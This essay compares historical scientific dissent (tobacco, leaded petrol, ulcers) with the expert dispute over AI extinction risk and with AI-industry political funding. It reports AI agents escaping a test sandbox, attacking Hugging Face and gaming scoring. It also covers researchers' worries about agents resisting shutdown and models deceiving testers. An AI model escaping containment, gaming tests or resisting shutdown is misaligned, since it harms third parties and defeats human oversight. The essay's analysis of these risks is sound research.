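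The Oxford Lead Symposium says that the makers of the petrol additive had dismissed earlier studies of this kind for weak methods, but it rates Needleman's methods as excellent. In 1983, however, a panel for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that his data neither supported nor refuted his conclusion. When he reanalysed the data, the result held, and by 1986 the agency had accepted it.

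In 1991 two psychologists who had agreed to testify for lead companies accused Herbert Needleman of scientific misconduct in his research on lead and children's IQ. He insisted on an open hearing. His university and later a federal office cleared him of misconduct, though both found errors in how he had described his work. Other teams had meanwhile studied children in several countries. In 2005 a combined analysis of seven such studies, covering 1,333 children, found that children with more lead in their blood had lower IQs, even at levels doctors had once considered safe.

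*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) calls Kehoe the lead industry's "designated spokesman". Needleman was hardly neutral, but his word was not the only evidence of Kehoe's ties to the industry, since Kehoe had openly held a senior post at Ethyl, which sold the lead additive.

### Stomach ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Most doctors thought bacteria could hardly survive in stomach acid. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and they published their first letters on the subject in *The Lancet* in 1983. A year later they reported on 100 patients who had come in for a stomach examination. They had found the bacteria in 58, including nearly all of those with ulcers.

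That didn't prove much by itself. Critics answered that the bacteria might have moved into already damaged tissue, just as Fisher had suggested that early cancer might lead people to smoke. An Australian conference had turned down one of the first reports. But the new data were easy to check, and other laboratories soon found the same bacteria.

In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria he thought caused ulcers, and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. A later trial was much better evidence than this famous experiment. In 1988 he, Warren and their colleagues reported that they had randomly assigned 100 infected patients with ulcers to different treatments, some of which killed the bacteria. Within a year, 84 per cent of healed ulcers had come back among patients who were still infected, compared with 21 per cent among those whose infection had gone.

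In 1994, 11 years after the first letters, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Researchers spent most of those 11 years obtaining the evidence that critics had reasonably asked for, though people often tell the story as one of a profession refusing to listen.

### The cases compared

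| Dissenter and first claim | Funding | Publication | Testable claim | Response to contrary evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, 1957 | Consultant to the tobacco industry | Letters and lectures, using other people's data | Yes, on inhaling and on twins | Answered some critics but ignored the 1952 figures | Wrong |
| Berkson, 1950s | Salary from the Mayo Clinic | Papers on statistical method | Partly: selection effects should fade | Raised new objections after researchers had answered old ones | Wrong |
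| Christy and Spencer, 1990 | Mainly government grants | Peer-reviewed papers and a public record | Yes, the temperature trend | Corrected errors but kept their broader view | Wrong about the trend |
| Patterson, 1965 | Government and oil industry grants, some of which he lost | Peer-reviewed papers | Yes, lead in old ice | Collected new samples that could have refuted him | Right |
| Needleman, 1979 | Mainly government grants | Peer-reviewed papers | Yes, lower scores in other children | Reanalysed his data | Right |
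| Marshall and Warren, 1983 | Hospital posts and some support from a drug company | Peer-reviewed papers, after an early rejection | Yes, fewer relapses after treatment | Ran a trial that could have refuted them | Right |

Funding doesn't reliably separate the dissenters who proved right from those who didn't. It sets Fisher apart from most of the others, but an observer who relied on it would have trusted Berkson and had doubts about Patterson, whose grants came partly from the oil industry. Muller and Wynder also show that a scientist can disappoint a sponsor. Publication doesn't separate the two groups either. The three who proved right had all collected new data of their own, but so had Christy and Spencer.

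Nobody should read anything into the fact that half of these dissenters were right, because all of them are here for being well known.

### Vindication as a marker

Dissenters often compare themselves to people who were later vindicated, such as Marshall and Warren or, more often, Galileo. Vindication is good evidence that a claim was right, but it arrives too late to guide a decision. In 1970 an official considering limits on lead in petrol couldn't have waited for studies that appeared in 1979 and 2005.

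The famous cases also make dissenters seem right more often than they are. In an invented example, 1,000 scientists reject an established finding and 20 of them are right. Historians write about all 20, but only two of the 980 who were wrong. Of the 22 dissenters readers learn about, 91 per cent were right, compared with 2 per cent of the full 1,000. Nobody has counted the real numbers, and doing so would be hard because most failed dissenters leave little trace.

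Philip Burch, a professor of medical physics at Leeds whom few people remember, published a 452-page book in 1975 denying that smoking is the main cause of lung cancer. Peto answered him in a review. Burch (1977) replied in *The Biology of Cancer* that recorded deaths had risen at about the same time in men and women, although women had started smoking some 30 years later. Burch was wrong, even though he had published in *The Lancet*, quoted his opponents and answered their objections with data.

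Stories about persecution have a similar weakness. Critics insulted Patterson, but insults were common in the smoking dispute too, and in 1957 Fisher applied the word "terrorist" to the other side. If nine in ten dissenters who are right meet hostility, and so do nine in ten who are wrong, by Goldman's arithmetic hostility is no evidence either way.

An earlier success by the same person is a little more informative, but how much depends on the skill involved. Fisher had an extraordinary record, but Doll quotes two of Fisher's colleagues, who wrote after his death that he was at his best with small, self-contained sets of data and was never much interested in assembling large amounts from different sources. The case against smoking required assembling data in that way. Linus Pauling had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry before he claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and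 two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit.

Patterson had also moved into a new field, as his critics pointed out. But his central claim was about how much lead there was in water, ice and people, and he was probably better than anyone else alive at measuring it. He had much less authority on how lead affected people's health. An observer in 1965 could have recognized this difference by asking what each part of his argument depended on.

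### Response to contrary evidence

How dissenters respond to contrary evidence looks like a better marker, but those who are right rarely face much sound evidence against them. Patterson conceded nothing in response to dozens of studies by Kehoe, and neither did Fisher, at least in public, in response to what he called 19 "mere repetitions" of Doll and Hill's findings. Both men must have looked stubborn to a newspaper reader.

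They differed in what they did next. Patterson went to collect ice that would have refuted his argument if it had contained as much lead as modern snow. Marshall and Warren took the same risk with their ulcer trial. Fisher took a smaller risk with the twins, since his theory would have been weaker if identical pairs had been no more alike than fraternal ones. But he didn't look for twins with lung cancer, and he didn't discuss Doll and Hill's later figures on inhaling, which included part of what he had asked for.

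This test is fairly good at identifying people who are doing research in earnest, but it can't identify who is right. Christy and Spencer responded to two serious corrections about as well as anyone could ask, yet the record they had defended was wrong. This limitation matters less when the aim is to tell genuine dissent from manufactured doubt. The tobacco companies fail the test, because they went on saying for decades after the Surgeon General's 1964 report that it was an open question whether smoking causes lung cancer.

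The test can also be unfair. If Bodmer's story is true, Fisher was changing his mind in private while his published work showed no sign of it, and an observer who took his silence for bad faith would have been wrong. Berkson is also hard to judge, because a critic who turns to a new objection may be evading the answer to the last one or may have found another real problem.

Observers can apply part of the test during a dispute without understanding all the science. They can ask the majority for its two or three strongest results and check whether the dissenter discusses them. In 1958 someone could have taken Fisher's articles to a library and noticed that he kept citing the inhaling figures from 1950 and left out those from 1952. The method doesn't work until contrary evidence exists. For Christy and Spencer, that was about eight years after the first paper, when critics had found the errors.

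The same checks are worth applying to the majority. Specialists in stomach disease were sceptical of Marshall and Warren, but they repeated the work and changed their advice after the trials. Kehoe and Patterson both testified at US Senate hearings on air pollution in 1966, and Kehoe still maintained that leaded petrol was no danger to the public. A senator could have asked him which of his studies included people who had never been exposed to industrial lead.

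## Is the expert dispute over AI risk a genuine one?

The disputes over smoking, leaded petrol and stomach ulcers are settled, so anyone can look up who was right. Nobody can do that yet for AI risk, and it isn't clear which side is the dissenting one.

### The main positions

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he has told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, does not seem unreasonable to him. His main reason is that people have almost no experience of controlling anything cleverer than themselves. He expects advanced systems to seek more control whatever goals people give them, because control helps with nearly any goal. He thinks they could do harm without robots, by causing chaos through talking to people or by designing biological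 viruses.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, was fairly relaxed about the dangers of AI until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He worries most about agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, because an agent might resist being switched off if that would stop it from succeeding. He would rather build powerful systems that answer questions and pursue no goals. He thinks even a small chance of catastrophe justifies precautions, though he doesn't claim to know that one is likely.

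Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thinks human-level AI is possible but that current methods won't reach it. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and he argues that this leaves them without a working grasp of the physical world or a real ability to plan. He also expects people to cope with the dangers as they appear. In a podcast interview, he predicted that everyone would have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also said that new techniques spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

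Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out another view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did. A laboratory may improve a method in months, but someone still has to turn it into a product, and hospitals and banks then have to test it and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives people time to keep control. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives power, and that anyone has a sound basis for putting a number on the risk of extinction.

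Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as the exploitation of the workers who label its training data. This is largely a claim about priorities, so showing that Hinton's estimate is accurate or far too pessimistic would not settle it.

### What 1,580 researchers said

A few famous people can quarrel while the rest of their field agrees. The best evidence on the wider field comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the project wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10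 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question from the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which asked what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between rounds. The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, when the mean was 18.3 per cent.

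Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. A quarter put it at 1 per cent or less. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, so the commentator Hanania goes too far in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by concluding from these estimates that the field can't agree on anything. Respondents did split evenly on what pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

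Researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of an alarmist bias in the 2023 round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent.

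Those are good answers, but they can't show what the people who never replied would have said. Suppose that in 2024 the people who didn't reply were only half as likely to put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The share for the whole group would then be:

0.10 × 51 + 0.90 × 25.5 ≈ 28 per cent

So even if this bias were strong, more than a quarter of published researchers would still estimate a risk higher than anyone would accept for a flight.

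The numbers are rough. The same respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but every occupation to become automatable only by 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. A survey that asks for a number also doesn't show which experts think the risk can't be estimated. In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematicians put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

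Critics who call extinction a distraction can also find support in the survey. In it, 83 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Only 3 per cent of the more than 4,000 researchers in a different survey named existential risk as their main concern. Both results are compatible with a median of 10 per cent, since someone can take a remote danger seriously and still worry more about a present one.

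### Two months of argument

People might disagree this much because they haven't heard each other's reasons. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 specialists in AI or its risks who were concerned about AI, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). For about eight weeks the two groups read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and might change their minds.

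The two groups barely changed their estimates. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated how much each possible answer would change their views. Weighted by the likelihood of each answer, these changes would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one.

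The two groups were much closer when asked whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. So they disagreed less about whether AI could go badly wrong than about how soon and how completely. The institute found little sign that misunderstanding explained the remaining disagreement. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before expecting something unprecedented, and thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought that building something more capable than people is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise.

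The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and took place before AI agents were in wide use. Their failure to converge is not evidence of bad faith, since sincere people can be as hard to persuade as paid ones. But it suggests that more discussion alone won't settle the dispute soon.

### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) looks for the sources of disagreement about AI. It uses language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and sort each speaker's premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

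Guests had drawn 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and the rest neutral. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of these, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

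| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen. They talked a great deal about current facts but disagreed about them relatively little. Definitions account for the small remainder of the disagreement.

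LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, are a good example. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, and that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance. LeCun answers that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that countermeasures have followed every earlier breakthrough. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun's historical examples support his argument only if they apply to failures that nobody survives.

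A podcast host chose these speakers, so the percentages don't describe AI researchers in general. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check didn't cover the later comparisons. Koçak and colleagues analysed only what people said, which may not be why they hold their views, so a paid speaker with a well-built argument would look the same as a sincere one.

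### Weinel's criteria applied to both camps

Weinel's four criteria test whether a public dispute matches a live one among experts, and a dispute that fails any of them is counterfeit.

Both camps meet the criterion of conceptual continuity. Hinton argues from how neural networks learn, while LeCun points to things they fail to learn. Even Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is based on ordinary facts about software.

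The originator's expertise is harder to judge. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are clearly experts, but none of them started the dispute. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky were warning of catastrophe long before Hinton was. An official who treated Yudkowsky as the originator might dismiss the warnings, as Weinel dismissed Mbeki's, even though some of the field's most eminent researchers now give the same warnings.

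It is also unclear which expertise is relevant. Someone who knows how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily know how quickly hospitals will adopt it or whether governments could contain an accident. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Safety specialists know those ideas, but many chose the field because they were already worried about AI risk.

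Both camps have also run experiments. Concerned researchers have shown models deceiving their testers, and sceptics have shown that models which do well on familiar problems can fail on slightly altered ones. But no experiment on either side supports a risk estimate of 10 per cent or of 0.12 per cent. Someone who presents a deceptive model as proof that catastrophe is likely, or a chatbot's silly mistakes as proof that there is nothing to fear, goes further than the research, as Wakefield did at his press conference.

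The criterion of explicit argument is the easiest to apply to AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by Bengio, openly records that experts disagree about whether automating AI research would greatly speed up progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the same split. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

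The dispute is genuine by Weinel's criteria. But the survey contradicts two common claims about it, that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction and that experts agree a catastrophe is likely, so both fail the last test.

### Miller's conditions applied to both camps

Miller counts dissent as inappropriate if it violates any of three conditions. One of them, political legitimacy, concerns how a view comes to guide public action, so it applies to campaigns and companies more than to Hinton or LeCun as individuals. Both camps lobby governments, and companies on both sides have money at risk. People whose jobs or lives are at stake have had little say in either the race to build advanced AI or the proposals to restrict it. It would be hard to use this condition against only one camp.

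The fairness condition has the same problem here that Miller noticed with HIV drugs, because each camp says the other's mistake would hurt innocent people. If governments wrongly accept reassurance, everyone bears the risk, including people who have never used AI. If they wrongly accept the warnings, patients may wait longer for new medicines, and strict licensing may leave the technology in the hands of a few companies, a concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a danger in itself.

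The size of the possible losses matters too. Suppose a precaution would prevent a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as taking the precaution needlessly. By the same reasoning as for the solvent, the precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a slightly higher figure, so both groups would accept the precaution. If the catastrophe were only 100 times as bad, the threshold would be about 1 per cent, and only the concerned group would accept it. Two people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 could therefore support the same modest safety tests and disagree only about more burdensome measures, such as halting development.

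Miller's third condition requires a standard of proof that evidence could meet, and some arguments on both sides violate it. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee of permanent safety but also argues that no method of checking software can give complete certainty, so no safety record could satisfy him. A sceptic who won't worry until an AI has caused a catastrophe makes the same mistake about proof of danger, and repeats Robert Kehoe's demand that critics of leaded petrol prove harm first. The participants in the adversarial collaboration did better, because they named results that would change their minds. But the expected change was so small that most of their disagreement would remain whatever happens by 2030.

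Miller's method of asking what best explains a consensus can't settle the dispute over AI risk, because there is no consensus. An outsider can still ask what best explains the agreement within each camp. Both camps include people from universities and companies who use different arguments, so neither looks like a group repeating one source.

### What the publication record shows

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. All three would rank near the top of the field by any count of papers or citations. They don't differ much in training either, since LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher. Their credentials therefore don't help an outsider choose between them, and a two-to-one majority among old colleagues is very weak evidence.

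Publication records were much more useful in the climate dispute, where very few of the most published researchers were unconvinced that humans were warming the planet. Nobody has shown a similar pattern in either direction for AI. The 1,580 people whose answers AI Impacts analysed had all recently published in a leading venue, yet the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent. Publication records can show that a commentator who claims expertise has done no AI research, but thousands of qualified people would still disagree with one another.

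### There is no settled finding to deny

The markers did not distinguish the two sides of the AI dispute because they help to explain why someone rejects an established finding. In tobacco and climate, researchers had already established one, so a dissenter's money or thin record was relevant. Researchers could count deaths among smokers, but survey estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are judgements about an event that has never happened. Neither Hinton nor LeCun is a contrarian by this definition, since neither rejects a well-supported finding about the chance of catastrophe.

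The figure of 10 per cent turns up repeatedly in estimates of AI risk, but the estimates don't confirm one another because they answer different questions. Hinton has used it for the chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade. In the AI Impacts survey, it is the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion.

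The absence of a finding doesn't rule out manufactured doubt. The cigarette companies began their campaign while honest scientists still disagreed, and a company could do the same with AI. But an outsider can't infer such a campaign from someone's disagreement with Hinton, or manufactured alarm from someone's agreement with him.

Some narrower questions have firmer answers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and outwit it.

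The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) presents this attack as partly what people who fear a loss of control have long predicted, since the agents broke rules while pursuing a goal that humans had set. The attack shows that agents can act outside the limits their developers intend. But people discovered it and were able to investigate it, so it doesn't show that a failure could become impossible to reverse, which is what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

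| Question | Evidence so far | Is there a finding to deny? |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI agents acted outside their developers' limits? | Documented incidents | Yes |
| Do many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously? | Surveys with low response rates | Yes, though the exact share is uncertain |
| Could AI soon make six years' progress in two? | Median forecasts of 20% from AI forecasting experts and 8% from superforecasters | Not yet, but time will tell |
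| Will AI cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control? | Arguments and personal estimates | No |

An outsider can already apply the older markers to the first question. If a company told customers that its agents always stay within their limits while its own incident reports described agents exceeding them, it would be doing what the cigarette makers did. An outsider could recognise this without knowing how likely human extinction is.

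## Who pays for doubt and for alarm about AI risk?

In 2018 Seth Baum, an American researcher on global catastrophes, asked whether companies might one day use the tobacco industry's methods to play down the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much cleverer than people. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He admitted that a person can have both motives for making a single statement.

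Baum had several reasons to expect politicised scepticism about AI. Some of the world's largest companies were building the technology and would want to fight any rules that threatened their profits. They wouldn't need to invent sceptics, because the field already had plenty of sincere ones. Many computer scientists remembered the "AI winters", when bold predictions failed and funders cut budgets, and were wary of new predictions. Evidence about a machine that nobody had built was also bound to stay uncertain. The people who knew most about the danger were also creating it, which Baum compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

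Baum had little evidence that anyone was already manufacturing doubt about AI risk. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and much of the argument took place in academic journals. He was suspicious of a few cases, such as the doubts expressed by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, which suited their businesses. But a survey of 45 projects working towards human-level AI had found only two that dismissed the risks. Baum also foresaw the opposite tactic, in which a company talks about the danger to look responsible and avoid regulation. People now accuse AI companies of both tactics.

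### Two political networks

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs and related groups. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI.

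Election records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) show that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI, gave $50 million between them to a group that opposes curbs on AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later with support from people who want stricter rules.

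| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One light national framework in place of state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to pass their own |
| Large donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; the Brockmans | Anthropic, which gave at least $40 million to an affiliate, Public First Action |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
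| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the company's own gift could not be spent on elections, but a restricted gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning.

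The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) quotes his explanation that the super PAC had become a "distraction" at the company.

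OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity and that no outside political group speaks for the company. The newsletter Obsolete collects evidence of closer ties. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has said he helped set up Leading the Future but was no longer involved in running it. In June 2026 the head of its sister organisation called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI denied being one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework for AI.

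Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors as one industry's attempt to buy influence. That is a fair complaint about money in elections, but the two networks wanted opposite laws, so a voter who knew only that a candidate had AI money behind him could not have known which laws his backers wanted. Even a voter who knew the donor could still have misjudged the candidate's position. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

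### Paid posts and disguised accounts

Build American AI, the sister organisation of the super PAC Leading the Future, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It had received $500,000 from the super PAC by the end of 2025. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the nonprofit had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, roughly a dollar a name, on advertisements to recruit the 500,000 "grassroots" supporters it boasted about. The advertisements asked people for their contact details to help America "beat China". Neither organisation answered Transformer's questions.

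In May 2026 *WIRED* reported that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The reporter, Taylor Lorenz, had received an offer herself. Earlier in the campaign, lifestyle influencers had praised American innovation. One of them, with 1.4 million followers, labelled her post as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. By the time the Russian news site The Insider published *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, someone had edited the post to mention Build American AI. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no money. The software company Palantir, whose executives Leading the Future had listed as supporters, also denied funding them.

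Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had already found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that seemed to oppose each other. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer" claimed to be one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle in reply to a warning about AI. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, somebody was being paid to make worried people look dangerous, and outsiders who judged those people by "John Doomer" would have been misled by an imitation their opponents created. This is still an allegation by two critics of the campaign, and the evidence for the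 influencer payments is stronger.

A wider investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, followed the tracking links in thousands of posts. It concluded that the marketing firm Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles about AI, including attacks on "AI doomers". Only three of the articles, which came from at least two dozen campaigns, urged caution about AI. One post named Build American AI as the advertiser, but most didn't say that anyone had paid for them, and it's unclear who commissioned them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

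The worried side pays for persuasion too. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign to persuade Republicans to support AI safeguards. Public First Action has also presented itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", although Transformer noted that its only disclosed donor was a technology company then worth $380 billion. Nobody has reported disguised accounts on that side, but the Midas Project, which did much of the investigating, criticizes the industry and may have looked less hard for them there.

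### Has anyone paid for scientific doubt?

These campaigns had little to do with science. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI. The influencers talked about China and jobs. The cigarette companies, by contrast, had paid for research and expert witnesses as well as advertising.

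Journalists have not reported any company paying a scientist to dispute the evidence on catastrophic AI risk. This is only weak evidence that none has, since the cigarette companies' files stayed closed for decades. But the campaigns exposed so far are ordinary political advertising, some of it deceptive, and they give no reason to think that LeCun, Narayanan or any other scientific sceptic is insincere.

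The closest parallel to the tobacco case concerns social media addiction rather than AI risk. In March 2026 Meta and YouTube were in court, accused of designing addictive products. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that their experts argued the evidence was too weak to blame the products. Cigarette makers used the same defence, although a defendant whose product was harmless would use it too.

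Some critics trace the influence further back, to who pays for university research. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) compares AI companies to tobacco companies and says that AI companies' funding of researchers and institutes creates conflicts of interest that news coverage often fails to mention. She cites a 2021 paper by Abdalla and Abdalla that draws the same comparison. The historian Naomi Oreskes compares technology companies' tactics to those of the tobacco industry in *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention.

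A conflict of interest is a reason to look for a funding effect. Someone could sort papers on AI risk by who paid for them, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking, but deciding which conclusion suits the sponsor would be hard. Cigarette companies always wanted papers to conclude that smoke was harmless, whereas an AI company might prefer the conclusion that its models are safe, that its rivals' models are dangerous, or that all models are too powerful for anyone but a few careful firms to handle.

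### The charge of manufactured alarm

Critics who suspect that last motive contrast AI companies with tobacco companies. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argues that older industries asked for more research whenever someone found evidence of harm, while AI executives draw attention to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. He says this is a new strategy, which not even the nuclear industry tried, though it had a real catastrophe to fear.

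His evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing more powerful language models, but none of them paused. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words and praising the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the Act.

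These dates would also fit sincere warnings. ChatGPT's release a few months earlier had alarmed people with nothing to sell, such as Bengio. The failure to pause makes the executives look less sincere, but someone can honestly want every company to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril has no document showing a plan. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting like the one in New York in 1953, but says executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and used it.

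O'Sullivan, who teaches at University College Cork, makes the fullest case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that executives who warn about superintelligence make themselves look indispensable, as the only people who can protect everyone from what they are building. Governments then set up bodies to study future systems, while warehouse workers whose movements software dictates get little help. He also points out that a company can justify an enormous valuation by claiming to be making humanity's last invention.

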